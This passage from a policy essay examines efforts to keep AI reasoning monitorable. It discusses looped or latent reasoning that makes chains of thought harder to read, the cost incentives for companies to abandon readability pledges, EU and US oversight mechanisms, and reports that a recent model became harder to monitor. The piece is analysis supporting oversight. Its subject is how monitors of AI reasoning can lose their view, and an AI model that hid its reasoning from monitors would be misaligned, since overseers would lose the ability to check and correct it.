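The more awkward problem is that the plan depends on employees being willing to talk to outsiders. That was Korbak's job, and he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he did it. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, an engineer deciding what to tell an evaluator doesn't know them. Clear written rules, which the letter asked for, would help evaluators as much as employees.

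### What a competitor would gain by breaking the rule

A company that kept its models readable while its rivals didn't might lose customers to them. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* calls what a company gives up to keep its models readable a "monitorability tax" and says nobody can know its size until an unreadable model beats the best readable ones. Looping is one way rivals could save money. According to Understanding AI, a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory, which makes it cheaper to run.

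Suppose looping cuts running costs by 20 per cent. A company that spends £10bn a year on running its models would then save £2bn by breaking an agreement. Under a voluntary pledge, it would risk only its reputation, and only if somebody found out. A pledge could still help, because a company might be glad to hold back if it could see that its competitors were doing so too. Verification therefore matters more than the exact wording, and a pledge that binds only if others can confirm compliance is more useful than an unconditional one that nobody can check.

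A complete ban on latent reasoning would need careful wording. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion, includes a suggestion that companies could keep scaling as long as their monitoring stayed ahead of their models. If monitoring fell behind, they could improve it or undo whatever had made the reasoning less readable. A sceptic replies that people would fight over whether the monitoring was good enough, and that the decision would always favour release. Undoing a change can also mean paying to repeat an entire training run. The sceptic's point seems right about any rule that a company applies to itself. It has less force against a numerical limit on depth, because such a limit leaves less to argue about and a company can check it before training starts.

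Europe has a weaker but more official mechanism. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that the European Union's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code are supposed to tell the office about anything that affects whether their safeguards work, and the code lists less legible reasoning as an example. The office can ask questions that a journalist can't. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that truthfully reports that its new model is harder to monitor also complies with the code and can keep selling the model, so it has little to gain from breaking the rule.

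A law could go further and forbid certain designs, but the penalty would have to exceed the gain from breaking it. European fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with £50bn in sales, the maximum would be £1.5bn, less than the £2bn that looping would save it in the example. An order to withdraw the model would be a much stronger deterrent. A strict national law might also push research abroad, so *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* considers an international agreement, which it describes as difficult but possible if the United States and China both come to see monitoring as essential to safety.

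American policy has so far taken a different approach. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord and agreed milestones with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these: an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and minimum internal controls and a board committee's review by the end of January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could do that by monitoring its models' actions, even if nobody can read their reasoning. An auditor could still ask about monitorability, but none of the milestones requires it.

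### Whether the campaign changed what was built

There is little evidence that the campaign delayed anything. Meta's researchers published Coconut in 2024, yet the first prominent report of recurrence in a leading commercial model came in September 2026, 14 months after the position paper. Some laboratories may have avoided recurrence because of the paper, but looped models are also hard to train well at a large scale, and companies may have needed the time to learn how.

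There is a little more evidence that the campaign limited the change. Pachocki had signed the paper, and he defended Astra by arguing that it stays close to the older design rather than that readable reasoning no longer matters. He therefore probably gave readability some weight while OpenAI was building the model. But engineers might have chosen a modest amount of looping because more of it wasn't worthwhile. Balesni's internal proposal can't have had much effect on Astra, because OpenAI released the model within weeks of it.

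The campaign did the most to expose the change. Because researchers had spent a year developing tests and asking companies to publish the results, Astra's system card contained figures that outsiders could compare with those for earlier models. Without those figures, people might have learned only that the new model was faster and wrote less. The exposure was incomplete, because the claim about architecture came from an anonymous source rather than from any process the paper had proposed.

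The publicity may also have done harm. Researchers already knew about looped models, and ByteDance had published one, but they didn't know whether the idea worked in a frontier model. The Information's article suggested that it did, and the outcry spread the news to every competitor. Pachocki's worry about a race was convenient for OpenAI but also reasonable. If two or three laboratories now adopt deeper recurrence because they believe that OpenAI has, the harm from the publicity could outweigh the good done by the tests.

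Publicity hasn't reversed the decline so far. In November, after the outcry, the dismissals and its own statement supporting monitorability, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even harder to monitor in some tests.
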